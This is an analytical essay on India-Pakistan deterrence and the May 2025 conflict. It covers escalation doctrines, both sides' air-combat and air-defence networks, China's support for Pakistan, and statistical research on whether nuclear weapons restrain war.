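Pakistan's later policy of full-spectrum deterrence covers much more than the four conditions for nuclear use described earlier, which concerned the survival of the state. General Khalid Kidwai, then in charge of Pakistan's nuclear forces, gave those conditions to visiting Italian physicists in January 2002. In *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited*, Faisal, Khan and Saadia (2026) interpret full-spectrum deterrence as a promise to meet any aggression on Pakistani territory with nuclear options. They say it held until May 2025, but it seems unlikely to have survived Balakot, where Indian jets bombed Pakistani territory and Pakistan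 responded with conventional force.

Two days after the 2025 ceasefire, Modi set out a new Indian policy. He said that India had only paused its military operation, would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war, would not be deterred by "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments behind them. Sood takes this to mean that India may not spare the Pakistani military at the start of its next strikes. War on the Rocks' *Operation Sindoor and the Evolution of India’s Military Strategy Against Pakistan* describes the broader change as a move from threats meant to alter Pakistan's behaviour to strikes meant to wear down the militants directly.

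A few gunmen can put India under pressure to keep such a promise, because Modi's government would suffer politically if it ignored an attack. A militant group that wanted a war would therefore have a fair chance of starting one. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) recommends that India drop the policy and that Pakistan enforce its ban on anti-India groups.

### Did India call a nuclear bluff?

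Indian officials say the 2025 fighting expanded the room for conventional war. Chauhan denied that either country had come near the nuclear threshold, and said that "a new space for conventional operations has been created", according to Arab News' *From India-Pakistan to Iran and Ukraine, a new era of escalation* (2025). Arun Prakash, a retired Indian navy chief, also thinks the room has expanded.

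Pakistani officials draw the opposite conclusion from the same four days of fighting. South Asian Voices, which compared the two countries' accounts a year later, quotes Kidwai on Modi's initial order to spare Pakistani military sites: if this caution "was not a deterrence against escalation, what else was it?" Kidwai also says that Pakistan's counter-attack left India in need of a "rescue ceasefire". Akram adds that Pakistan's nuclear weapons kept India from trying Cold Start in 2019 and 2025.

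Many outside analysts worry more about the level of force at which the next conflict will begin than about who won the last one. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* says both militaries set troubling precedents in their choice of targets. BASIC, a British think tank, says the two countries are on a "collision course" because each has concluded that it can hit harder and faster next time. Strategists usually describe escalation as a ladder, but the Pakistani analyst Naeem Salik compares the 2025 crisis to an elevator that skipped several floors.

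Any of these accounts has to explain why India's strikes went deeper three times running while it never sent its army into Pakistan.

The Indian account explains the deeper strikes well. But if India had exposed the whole nuclear threat as a bluff, it should also have felt freer to use its army, where its advantage in numbers is greatest. Instead its generals now praise what they call non-contact warfare, which, as Lalwani and colleagues note, excludes ground incursions. India planned to seize land in 2002 and apparently has less interest in doing so now. It has shown that Pakistan will not answer every strike on its territory with nuclear weapons, which discredits the broadest version of full-spectrum deterrence. But the strikes did not test Kidwai's four conditions, because none came close to meeting them.

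The Pakistani account explains why India has not invaded, but it explains the rest of India's conduct poorly. The caution that Kidwai cites lasted little more than a day. India attacked air-defence sites on 8 May and air bases two nights later. Kidwai also claimed after the 2019 clash that Pakistan's reply had restored stability and allowed no "new normal", but India struck much harder in 2025. India also has other reasons to avoid a ground war. It would kill far more people and cost far more money than a few nights of missile strikes, and Pakistan can still get its army to the border quickly.

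The outside analysts' prediction that each round would start at a higher level of force fits the last three rounds, but not 2001–02 or 2008, when India did less than it had at Kargil. Those three rounds are a small sample, all under Prime Minister Modi, and the pattern may reflect his choices as much as nuclear deterrence. It also seems to apply only to strikes from a distance, since the ground raids of 2016 did not lead to bigger raids in 2019, let alone an invasion. An article in War on the Rocks (2019) warned that an Indian operation to seize land across the Line of Control would be much more likely to turn quickly into war.

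The limit on how far India can press Pakistan therefore appears to depend on the kind of force it uses. For strikes from a distance, the limit was higher than India's behaviour before 2016 suggested, and India has been discovering this as it acquires the weapons for such strikes. Nobody has tested the limit on a ground attack since both countries went nuclear, so there is no evidence that it has moved. If anything, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, has lowered it.

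India should also be careful about how much it infers from past strikes that did not lead to nuclear war. The Caravan compares a nuclear crisis to a slope in thick fog, where you can only find out how steep the ground is by taking another step. Suppose that an Indian planner in 2016 thought the risk of nuclear war from each round of strikes was equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. After three rounds without one, the planner should still give the 10 percent figure a 43 percent chance of being right. Even this calculation favors the optimists, because it treats a few raids on foot as a test of the same danger as missiles landing near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters.

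The deeper strikes have also achieved little. Sood concludes that India cannot claim to have changed Pakistan's behaviour. Lalwani and colleagues think non-contact warfare hurts Pakistan too little to change its behaviour, and point out that Indian officials themselves expect more attacks.

### What both sides have built since

Pakistan's main change is a conventional missile force. In May 2025, it felt unable to use its long-range Babur cruise missiles in a conventional war, and it fired none. The Babur can carry a nuclear warhead, and Faisal and colleagues explain that the organization in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons holds all the Baburs, so getting one ready could have looked like preparation for nuclear use.

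Pakistan has since set up an Army Rocket Force Command, which has its own missiles, staff and chain of command, separate from the nuclear forces. Its weapons include the Fatah-II ballistic missile and the Fatah-IV cruise missile, which has a range of up to 700 kilometres. On 13 October 2026 the army tested a longer-range Fatah-II that it says can manoeuvre past missile defences, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan successfully tests Fatah-2 extended-range ballistic missile* (2026). Five weeks later the army launched the supersonic Fatah-III. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Army launches Fatah-3 Supersonic Cruise Missile* (2026) describes it as strengthening the country's "conventional deterrence". Pakistan has also created the post of Chief of Defence Forces to coordinate the services.

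India has also been filling gaps in its forces. Lalwani and colleagues list a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites, a national air-defence system due by 2035, and work on guided rockets cheaper than the BrahMos, which costs almost $5 million a missile. India's own plans for an integrated rocket force and joint theatre commands were still unfinished in spring 2026. In June the army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, named long-range precision fire as one of the army's priorities in an interview with Rana (2026), *‘Army gearing up for a two-and-a-half front challenge’*.

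Neither side has sounded more cautious since the 2025 fighting. Dwivedi warned Pakistan to avoid provocations if it wanted to "remain on the world map", and Pakistan's military threatened to hit the farthest parts of India. *Op Sindoor 2.0 and Op Snow Leopard 2.0* (2026) reports that Dwivedi's successor, Dhiraj Seth, told officers in a July 2026 letter to be ready for "Operation Sindoor 2.0", a repeat of the 2025 campaign. In August Chauhan said that India had already planned more waves of strikes when the fighting stopped, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). Those plans presumably still exist and would be an obvious starting point for another campaign.

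Pakistan's new missiles could make India more cautious, since India would be more likely to lose some of its own air bases if it attacked Pakistan's. But the missiles could also make fighting more common. Faisal and colleagues see this as the central problem with Pakistan's approach, because the weapons that make a limited war easier to control also make it easier to start one.

### From deliberate to inadvertent escalation

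In *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (Foreign Affairs, May 2026), the American scholar Elizabeth Threlkeld argues that missile and drone strikes make a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons less likely than a ground war would, but that new weapons, targets and areas of conflict make inadvertent use more likely. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be ‘more dangerous’, analysts warn* (2026) quotes Threlkeld as expecting "deeper strikes, shorter timelines, and new domains" in the next conflict.

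The argument fits Pakistan's stated conditions for nuclear use. Pakistan's leaders could watch an invasion meet those conditions and decide how to respond. Missiles take no territory, so they give those leaders less reason to choose nuclear war. The danger with missiles is that Pakistan could misread a strike, as it might have misread the one on Nur Khan.

Threlkeld may understate how long this second danger has existed. In 2019, after one air strike and one air battle, Indian officials told Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved first. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, and either government may have been trying to alarm Washington. But if even part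 of the story is true, a much smaller fight than the one in 2025 caused a serious misunderstanding.

Pakistan's separate rocket force should remove one cause of such mistakes, if India believes that a Fatah missile never carries a nuclear warhead. India asks Pakistan to believe that the BrahMos never carries one either, but Pakistani writers don't believe this. Akram calls the BrahMos a nuclear delivery system and notes that India fired one into Pakistan in March 2022, apparently by accident. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the two countries were not fighting at the time.

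A faster war would also leave less time for outsiders to help. Akram estimates that each side would have about three minutes to react to a missile from the other, far less than the few hours Pompeo needed in 2019. Threlkeld still considers American mediation critical, but expects Trump's boasting about the 2025 ceasefire to make India less receptive to it.

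## What precision weapons and military networks bought in May 2025

The technical advantage shifted from Pakistan to India during the four days of fighting in May 2025. Pakistan did better in the air battle on 7 May because of its radars and long-range missiles, and India did better on the last night because of its drones and cruise missiles. Overall, the two air forces were close to even. In Naik and Fontanellaz's *When Strategy Met Geopolitics* (2026), Adrien Fontanellaz, who wrote the Swiss study of the air war, calls it the only battle between two first-tier air forces with similar equipment, similar training and nearly equal numbers. His claim can only be true of recent decades, and the numbers were nearly equal because India held back part of its larger air force.

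### How Pakistan's fighters may have found their targets

A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to hitting it. In a long-range air battle, several machines usually share the steps:

1. Ground radars detect aircraft approaching the border, but hills and the curve of the earth hide anything that is low or far away.
2. A radar plane circling well behind the border looks down over those obstacles and follows many aircraft at once.
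3. A data link, which is a radio network for sharing sensor readings, passes their positions to fighters nearer the border. The fighters can leave their own radars off, which makes them harder to detect.
4. A fighter fires a missile towards the point where the target should be when it arrives, and the data link sends corrections on the way.
5. Near the end of its flight, the missile turns on its own small radar and steers itself. The target's pilot may have no clear warning until then.

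Pakistan seems to have done roughly this on 7 May. According to the Swiss study, summarized in The Week's *Indian pilots deliberately exposed themselves to PAF jets during Op Sindoor* (2026), Pakistani ground radars and a Swedish-made Erieye radar plane detected the Indian formations shortly after midnight. Within twenty minutes they had identified eight groups totalling 60 aircraft, including 14 Rafales, and about a dozen more aircraft soon joined. The Erieye then sent targeting data to J-10C and JF-17 fighters, which fired Chinese PL-15 missiles with their radars off, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*.

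Pakistani officials gave Reuters much the same account in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025). They said the data link was a Pakistani system, Data Link 17, which connects Chinese equipment to other systems such as the Erieye.

Range mattered as much as the network. Two Indian officials told Reuters that the Rafale pilots believed they were safe beyond about 150 kilometres, the range usually given for the export version of the PL-15 missile. Pakistani officials say the missile that hit a Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away, and the Indian officials say it came from farther. The newsletter Missile Matters puts the export version's range at about 145 kilometres and that of China's own version at 200 to 300. Pakistan may have had a better missile than India thought, or the published figure may have been too low. A missile also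 reaches farther when its target is flying towards it. Pakistan could not surprise India with this range again.

Much of this reconstruction is uncertain. The Diplomat (2025) describes an ambush that relied on a Chinese data link, the XS-3, instead of the Pakistani one. Ground-based HQ-9 missiles may have caused some or all of the losses, in which case the fighters' part of the kill chain mattered less. Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) cites a study that found the Pakistanis missed the Indian strike formations and attacked aircraft on patrol inside India. If so, they used the network to find targets other than the aircraft doing the bombing.

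The claims about jamming are even weaker. Five Pakistani officials told Reuters that an electronic attack had confused the Rafale pilots. Indian officials denied this but admitted that Pakistan appeared to have disrupted their Russian-made Sukhoi fighters. Modern War Institute says nobody has verified that jamming played a part in the losses. The most extreme claim is in a post by the aviation writer Alan Warnes, reproduced in The Aviationist (2025). After speaking to Pakistan's air chief, Warnes wrote that Pakistan had cut India's satellite links, jammed its radars and brought down four Rafales. The evidence supports up to four Indian losses in total, and these included more than one type of aircraft.

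The Swiss study is a reasonable guide to the first night, partly because it has a reputation for favouring India, and a study with that bias would be unlikely to exaggerate Pakistan's success. The Pakistani writer Mustafa Bilal (2026), in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, complains that the study amplifies the Indian narrative.

### Did one supplier make the difference?

In *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pervaiz attributes Pakistan's success to an integrated set of Chinese systems, in contrast to India's mixture of Russian, French, Israeli and American equipment. Indian officials agree that buying from many countries has made it harder to build a similar network. The Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) gives an example. India wanted to put the European Meteor missile on its Tejas fighter, but the manufacturer would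 allow this only with an Indian or European radar. India chose an Israeli radar, and the project collapsed.

But Pakistan's network also combined Chinese equipment with a Swedish radar plane and, on most accounts, a Pakistani data link. India's air defences mixed Russian, Israeli and Indian weapons and performed well. Having many suppliers therefore makes a network harder to build, but not impossible. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Reuters that the side with the best picture of the situation won, and that the battle did not show Chinese or Western aircraft to be better. Lalwani and colleagues note that India had fewer radar planes and did not continuously track Pakistan's air force.

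### How India got through on the last night

When India began attacking Pakistan's air defences on 8 May, it relied mostly on uncrewed weapons. It sent Banshees, which are British target-practice drones, as decoys alongside two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and Harop. A Harpy circles until it detects a radar's signal, then dives at the source.

Pakistani radar crews who switched on their radars to track the decoys would reveal their position to the Harpies, but if they kept the radars off, they could not see what was coming next. India therefore did not need to destroy every radar. Clary suggests in his Stimson Center study that Pakistani crews may have switched their radars on less often after the first attacks, which would also have helped India.

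The larger attack came on 10 May. The Week's *India's S-400 ambushed PAF before BrahMos, Rampage missiles struck principal Air Force* (2026) reports that Su-30, Jaguar and Rafale aircraft fired BrahMos, SCALP and Rampage missiles at the bases. The deepest targets lay about 200 kilometres inside Pakistan, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, a French summary of the Swiss study. The BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so it covers that distance in under four minutes.

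Indian and Pakistani officials told Reuters that India's BrahMos missiles had repeatedly got through Pakistan's defences. They also said India had hit a surveillance plane in a hangar in southern Pakistan. This is better evidence that an aircraft was destroyed than anyone had in late May 2025. Not every missile succeeded. People in Pakistan found BrahMos and SCALP debris that may have come from failed shots, and no published image shows damage at Rafiqui, a base Pakistan says it defended.

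It is hard to tell how much the decoys and radar-hunting drones contributed. Clary points out that a Harop's warhead is too small for satellite images to confirm most of the damage India claimed. On 10 May India also fired from farther back and used more of a missile that Pakistan may have been unable to stop anyway. The drones probably helped, but the results of the last night would look much the same if India's success had come mainly from the missile's speed.

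Greater accuracy did not remove the nuclear danger for India. Ladwig, following the Swiss study, reports that satellite images later confirmed hits on the entrances to underground complexes near the Murid and Sargodha air bases. He finds no evidence that India was aiming at nuclear weapons, and he does not say that the entrances near Sargodha belong to the suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. If they do, General Chauhan's explanation that a stray munition probably fell there is harder to accept. An attacker whose missiles can hit a tunnel entrance can spare nuclear sites or threaten them, and the defender cannot tell which it intends.

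### Akashteer and the drone attacks

Pakistan sent its drones partly to make India switch on its radars, so that Pakistani listening equipment could map them. The Swiss study counts more than 300 drones in the first wave, 600 in the second and over 1,000 in all. According to Layton, India counted roughly 600 drones and says it used 750 short-range missiles and some 1,000 anti-aircraft guns against them.

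Akashteer is the Indian army's computerized command system for air defence. It connects the army's radars and weapons and feeds into a larger air force network, the Integrated Air Command and Control System. Ladwig describes how the two systems combined data from optical sensors, intercepted signals, civilian reports and brief use of radar into one picture of the sky. Because no single sensor had to cover everything, crews could leave most radars off, which kept Pakistan from mapping much of India's air defences.

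Guns and jammers dealt with most of the small drones, which saved the expensive missiles for bigger threats. Many of the guns were L-70s and Zu-23s that the army had been trying to replace for years. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the army had given them new sights, new motors and shells that burst in the air near a target.

The system worked less smoothly than Indian accounts suggest. Drones flying low along the border in Jammu and Kashmir got through gaps in its coverage. Lalwani and colleagues report that separate networks and slow manual merging of data may have delayed decisions, and quote an Indian colonel who wrote that "data delays persisted". Many of India's own drones used open radio frequencies that were easy to jam. The air defences still did their main job, since Pakistan caused almost no visible damage on the ground, but most of the drones they faced were crude.

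### What AI did

None of these accounts credits AI with a particular strike, interception or decision. Ladwig and the Carnegie Endowment both describe Akashteer in some detail without mentioning AI. Layton calls it automated, which does not imply AI, since ordinary software can combine radar tracks and show a gun crew which target is closest. The Harpy is also automated, but it homes in on radar signals, which requires no learning or judgement.

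An Asia-Europe Institute commentary refers to "AI-guided PL-15 missiles" but offers no evidence that AI guides them. A data link and a small radar in the missile's nose are enough to explain how a PL-15 finds its target.

Either side may have used machine learning behind the scenes, for example to sort intercepted signals or satellite images. But Lalwani and colleagues describe AI as something India wants after the war, to merge data faster and speed up decisions. The 2025 fighting therefore provides evidence about good networks and accurate missiles, but very little about what AI adds to them.

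The prospect of sales gives people a reason to exaggerate how well all these weapons performed. Shares in the company that makes the J-10C rose by more than 20 percent after the fighting, and Indonesia, which had already ordered Rafales, said it was considering the Chinese jet. India hopes to export the BrahMos. Clary found that even for the S-400, India's most celebrated air-defence weapon, Indian journalists close to the government disagreed about whether India had barely used it or had fired it more than ten times.

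### How much China helped

China supplied the fighters, the long-range missiles and much of the air-defence equipment, and has admitted sending people as well. On 7 May 2026 its state broadcaster showed interviews with two engineers from AVIC, which makes the J-10C. Chinascope names them as Zhang Heng and Xu Da, and says they gave technical and logistical support in Pakistan during the fighting. Choi and Zhang, in *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India*, describe this as China's first confirmation of such help. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026) says it may show a new way of selling arms, in which the seller's technicians stay on during a war.

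The more serious allegation is that China gave Pakistan intelligence during the fighting. In July 2025 India's deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said that Pakistan had "live updates of our important vectors from China", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026). Singh gave no evidence, and Pakistan denied the claim. A US congressional commission repeated it in November 2026, and China's foreign ministry has neither confirmed it nor rejected it outright.

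The same month, Indiablooms' *Chinese satellites made unusual Pahalgam passes before 2025 terror attack* (2026) reported findings by the Indian company Digantara that Chinese satellites had also observed Gujarat during the fighting. China called the claims about Pahalgam fabricated, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Even if the satellites did observe India, that would not show that China passed on the information, because China had its own reasons to watch the first big test of its weapons.

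Ladwig treats live Chinese intelligence-sharing with Pakistan as plausible but unproven, which seems right. Blaming China helps India explain its losses without admitting that it misjudged a missile. Pakistan's own radars had detected the Indian aircraft on 7 May, so it did not need Chinese satellites to see them. Outside intelligence would have been more useful for finding ground targets, such as air-defence batteries.

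Chinese help narrowed Pakistan's gap with India much more in air combat than in air defence. China supplied a fighter and missile that could hit India's best aircraft, but neither Chinese-made air defences nor Chinese engineers kept India's missiles out on 10 May. India now expects Pakistan to get more such help in the next war. *IAF Takes China, Pakistan Threats Seriously*, an interview by Bhattacharjya (2026), reports that the Indian air force is building its capacity to face the two countries acting together.

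### What the edge achieved politically

Pakistan's advantage on 7 May did not stop India and may even have pushed it further, because losing aircraft gave the Indian air force a strong reason to attack the Pakistani radars it had left alone. Three nights later, India's own advantage let it press further by hitting major air bases without sending a pilot across the border or moving its army up to the border. Le Rubicon argues that precision weapons have made the old debates about Cold Start, India's plan for a quick ground attack, obsolete.

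Being able to hit more targets does not necessarily make an opponent change its policy. Lalwani and colleagues think non-contact warfare hurts Pakistan too little to change its behaviour and destroys too little of its forces to weaken them much. It is also weak evidence of India's determination, because India spends and risks relatively little. A state that fires missiles from its own airspace does not show that it will accept heavy losses, as it would by sending an army across a border. Lalwani and colleagues suspect the strikes may become a longer-range version of the artillery duels that the two armies have fought in Kashmir for decades.

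The opposing argument is that deterrence can accumulate. Pakistan's generals may not change course after one night of strikes, but if every major attack brings a precise and painful reply, they may eventually decide that militants do them more harm than good. Naik, a group captain at an Indian air-power think tank, writes that the strikes of 2025 restored India's credibility and wants India to be able to punish Pakistan "rapidly and repeatedly". Clary also expects the losses to make both sides somewhat more cautious for a while. Ladwig calls the Indian approach "bounded punishment", meaning several days of accurate strikes with deliberate limits on targets and time, but he does not claim that it deters for long.

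The record so far gives little support to the cumulative argument, that deterrence builds up with each strike. The longest gap between the major crises described earlier, nearly eight years, followed the Mumbai attack of 2008, when India did not strike. The gap was under two and a half years after the raids of 2016 and a little over six after Balakot. That increase fits the argument, but these are only a few intervals, and many other things affected them, including a ceasefire in Kashmir from 2021.

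In the earlier calculation, accurate missiles raise the chance of winning only if hitting the target itself achieves the attacker's goal. A runway is easy to identify, and an accurate missile can put it out of use for a day. But Pakistan's army decides whether to support militants, and it gains at home from its rivalry with India, so damaging the runway may strengthen its position. India's technical edge therefore helped it much more to punish Pakistan than to compel it to change its policy.

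A strategy of repeated strikes also uses up missiles. India fired about 50 long-range weapons at Pakistani bases and radars in the final phase. At almost $5 million each, 50 BrahMos missiles would cost nearly $250 million, though the actual cost was probably lower because India also fired other types. India could easily afford one such night, but a month of them would take about 1,500 missiles. The Carnegie Endowment reports that within days of the ceasefire the Defence Ministry approved up to $4.8 billion in emergency purchases to refill stocks.

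The BrahMos is also better suited to fighting Pakistan than China. With a range of under 500 kilometres, it cannot reach China's industrial centres, and India could not afford to fire it in the numbers needed against well-protected bases in Tibet. Lalwani and colleagues warn India not to build its forces around a method that worked against its weaker neighbour.

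## Whether nuclear weapons caused the restraint

States limited their wars long before they had nuclear weapons, so the stronger side may have held back in these four clashes for other reasons. The most direct check is how the same rivals fought when one or both lacked nuclear weapons.

### The same rivals before the bomb

Kargil has a close precedent in the war of 1965. That August, Pakistan sent several thousand armed men across the ceasefire line in Kashmir, the forerunner of the Line of Control, to start an uprising. India crossed the line to seize the passes the infiltrators were using. On 1 September Pakistani tanks attacked towards the road that supplied Indian troops in Kashmir, and on 6 September India invaded Pakistan itself, advancing towards Lahore. In 1999 Pakistan again sent men across the line and threatened a supply road, but India kept its forces on its own side.

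The 1965 and 1999 wars differed in more than the presence of nuclear weapons. In 1965, India invaded Pakistani Punjab only after Pakistan's army had attacked openly with tanks, which it never did in 1999. But India had already crossed the ceasefire line in Kashmir in response to infiltration alone. The comparison is therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons kept India behind the Line of Control in 1999 than that they kept it out of Punjab.

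India went much further in 1971. Pakistan's army was suppressing a revolt in East Pakistan, and around ten million refugees had fled to India. India armed the rebels. After Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India overran the province in 13 days, and it became Bangladesh. India had no similar opportunity in any later crisis. East Pakistan lay about 1,600 kilometres from the rest of Pakistan, with Indian territory on three sides, and most of its people wanted the Pakistani army gone. In the west, India took some land but declared a ceasefire the day after the Pakistani surrender in Dhaka. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so something else limited the war there.

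India has not invaded Pakistan since the nuclear tests of 1998, but it had not done so in the 26 years before them either. Deterrence may have begun before the tests, since Sood notes some nuclear signalling in 1987 and 1990. Even so, about 15 years had passed without a war between 1971 and the first of that signalling.

A rough calculation shows that the absence of an invasion proves little by itself. India and Pakistan fought three wars between independence in August 1947 and the tests of May 1998, or about one every 17 years. If wars came at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 28 years since would be nearly one in five, leaving Kargil aside as a limited clash. At the rate up to 1971, about one war every eight years, the chance would be only about 3 percent. India also had strong reasons to attack after the assault on its parliament in 2001 and the Mumbai attack of 2008, which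 makes its decision not to invade harder to attribute to chance.

China and India provide a cleaner comparison, which counts against the nuclear explanation. In October 1962 China attacked at both ends of the disputed border, and within a month its troops in the east were close to the plains of Assam. In 2020 Chinese troops moved forward only a few kilometres, but China had stopped making deep advances long before India had the bomb. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) dates India's nuclear capability to 1988. In the 24 years between, China could have threatened India with nuclear weapons and India could not have replied in kind, yet China never repeated the advance of 1962. The two armies exchanged artillery fire on the Sikkim border in 1967, and in 1986–87 they faced each other in large numbers without fighting.

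In 1962 India's army was thinly spread and badly supplied, and many of its soldiers arrived at high altitude without winter clothing. By 2020 it could roughly match the Chinese forces at the border. The two governments had also agreed on rules for patrols, and China had a more important rival in the United States. Even in 1962 China limited itself. It declared a ceasefire after a month and withdrew from almost everything it had taken in the east, and neither side used combat aircraft.

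Comparing conflict before and after both sides had nuclear weapons is of little use for the Soviet Union and China. Bailo and Goldsmith find that the two countries had little conflict while only the Soviet Union had the bomb, from 1949 to 1964, and much more once both did. But they were allies for much of the earlier period, and the collapse of that alliance explains the change better than China's first few warheads do.

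### The statistical studies

Researchers have tried to overcome the shortage of cases by comparing every pair of states in every year. They record whether each pair had a war or a lesser military dispute, then check whether these were more or less common when both states had nuclear weapons.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared all pairs of states by whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was much less likely when both had them, but such pairs took more risks in smaller disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both wars and smaller disputes were more likely.

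Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable than those of previous studies. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, although they note that previous work implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to do so. These pairs were also neither more nor less belligerent at low levels, whereas the stability-instability paradox predicts more low-level conflict between them.

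That figure can't be taken literally. The usual statistical method is to find the effect size that makes the observed data most probable. If the data contain no war between nuclear-armed states, a tenfold reduction in risk fits well, a thousandfold reduction fits slightly better, and a millionfold reduction fits better still. Because a larger reduction always fits better, the software reports whatever number it had reached when it stopped searching. The estimate in the millions very probably came about this way.

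The absence of war is also less surprising than it sounds. Bailo and Goldsmith's data cover 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1954 to 2010, for a total of 1,115 years across all pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war every year, there would still be a 33 percent chance of finding no wars. Many of the pairs had nothing to fight about. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, had no military conflict of any kind with each other.

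With so few wars to count, how researchers classify Kargil can change the result. They usually call a conflict a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle, and estimates of the Kargil dead start at around 950. According to Steve Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, the standard data set of military disputes starts the Kargil dispute in 1993, because the coders treated years of small skirmishes and the fighting of 1999 as one confrontation. The data set counts the dispute as a war for Pakistan but not for India. It puts the deaths in 1999 as low as 352, which is fewer than the Indian army's count of its own dead.

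A study that dates wars by the year the dispute began will place Kargil in 1993. India and Pakistan both had the bomb by then if Pakistan's capability is dated to 1990, but not if it is dated to the 1998 tests. A study that requires both sides to have been at war will leave Kargil out. An estimated effect in the millions is possible only if the data contain no wars between nuclear-armed states, so the study that produced it can't have counted Kargil as one. Bell and Miller's finding should hold whether or not Kargil is counted, because neither zero wars nor one is enough to rule out chance. For the same reason, the finding does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect.

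Later studies have not settled the matter. Bell and Miller had also found that a nuclear-armed state got into more low-level conflict with states that lacked the bomb, apparently because its interests grew once it had the weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found that this effect largely depended on treating very different pairs of states as comparable. It found stronger evidence of deterrence, in that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state. Similarly, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), a study of international crises from 1945 to 2000, found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence, although crises were about as common as before.

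Bailo and Goldsmith object to studies that compare every pair of states, in which Botswana and Costa Rica count as much as India and Pakistan. On Bailo and Goldsmith's six-point scale of conflict, pairs with two nuclear-armed states score 0.25 and pairs with none score 0.01, but this may only mean that states with dangerous enemies build nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the measured conflict between nuclear-armed states, in under 2 percent of the observations.

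They instead compare each pair of rivals with an artificial pair. For India and Pakistan, they combine other pairs of states in proportions that reproduce the two countries' record of conflict before 1990. Egypt and Israel make up 57 percent of the mixture, Greece and Turkey 32 percent, and two Latin American pairs the rest. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the level predicted by the mixture. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the prediction, near zero. Conflict between the United States and North Korea was lower than predicted after 2006, though there were only four years of data. The paradox therefore appeared in one of the three cases.

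Even that one case is doubtful. Egypt and Israel, who make up more than half of the artificial rival, signed a peace treaty in 1979, which India and Pakistan never did. An insurgency also broke out in Indian-administered Kashmir around 1989, just before the comparison begins. Either difference could explain why India and Pakistan fought more than the artificial rival predicts.

The method also cannot show whether nuclear weapons made India more careful, because it does not distinguish the invasion of East Pakistan from a fight over ridges in Kargil. Its scale gives the same top score for deaths to any country that loses 1,000 soldiers or more, so the Kargil war rates as highly as the wars of 1965 and 1971. Because the scores are five-year averages and there were skirmishes before 1999, the years around Kargil even rate as the most violent.

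Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, add proxy fighting to the data and find that two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. They think earlier results were mixed because researchers had left out proxy conflict. If they are right, some of the apparent restraint is a shift from direct fighting to fighting through proxies. But Pakistan was already sending irregular fighters into Kashmir in 1947, so nuclear weapons did not introduce the practice there.

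Together, the studies moderately support the idea that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on their owners. They provide almost no evidence about how far a state will go once it has started fighting another nuclear power.

### Other reasons to hold back

The rival explanations were present in different combinations in the four clashes.

| Possible cause | Ussuri 1969 | Kargil 1999 | Galwan 2020 | May 2025 |
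|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's nuclear weapons | Few and vulnerable | Few, readiness uncertain | Chinese experts gave them little thought | Enough to alarm Washington |
| Limited aims | An island Moscow had once been ready to give up | Recovering the ridges | Small pieces of disputed land | Punishment, without taking land |
| Terrain | A minor obstacle | Hard on the ridges, easy in Punjab | Hard throughout the area | Mattered little to missiles |
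| Parity at the front | Soviet officers felt outnumbered | Only at first | Roughly equal | In the air, until the last night |
| Outside pressure | Little on Moscow | Mostly on Pakistan | Little on China | Strong on both sides |
| Trade at risk | Little | Little | A great deal | Very little |

Four clashes are too few to tell six possible causes apart. But for each cause other than nuclear fear, one of the clashes provides the best test of whether that cause or nuclear fear explains the restraint.

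Limited aims are easier to separate from nuclear fear at Galwan than in other clashes. China wanted little and stopped early, though India's nuclear weapons hardly worried Chinese experts. China had also been content with small gains on that border before India had the bomb. In other cases the two causes are harder to separate, because a government may want less from a fight when it is afraid of nuclear war. *Threading the Needle* argues that an attacker who keeps to limits on area, targets, forces and time reassures its opponent that it is not trying to overthrow the government or seize the country. The opponent then has less reason to use nuclear weapons. An attacker who understands this will choose modest aims from the start, and those aims will look like an independent cause of its restraint.

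Terrain is easiest to rule out as the reason for restraint in May 2025, though mountains may explain much of what happened at Galwan. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan but did not send tanks across the border, even though the plains of Punjab are good country for tanks, as India showed in 1965.

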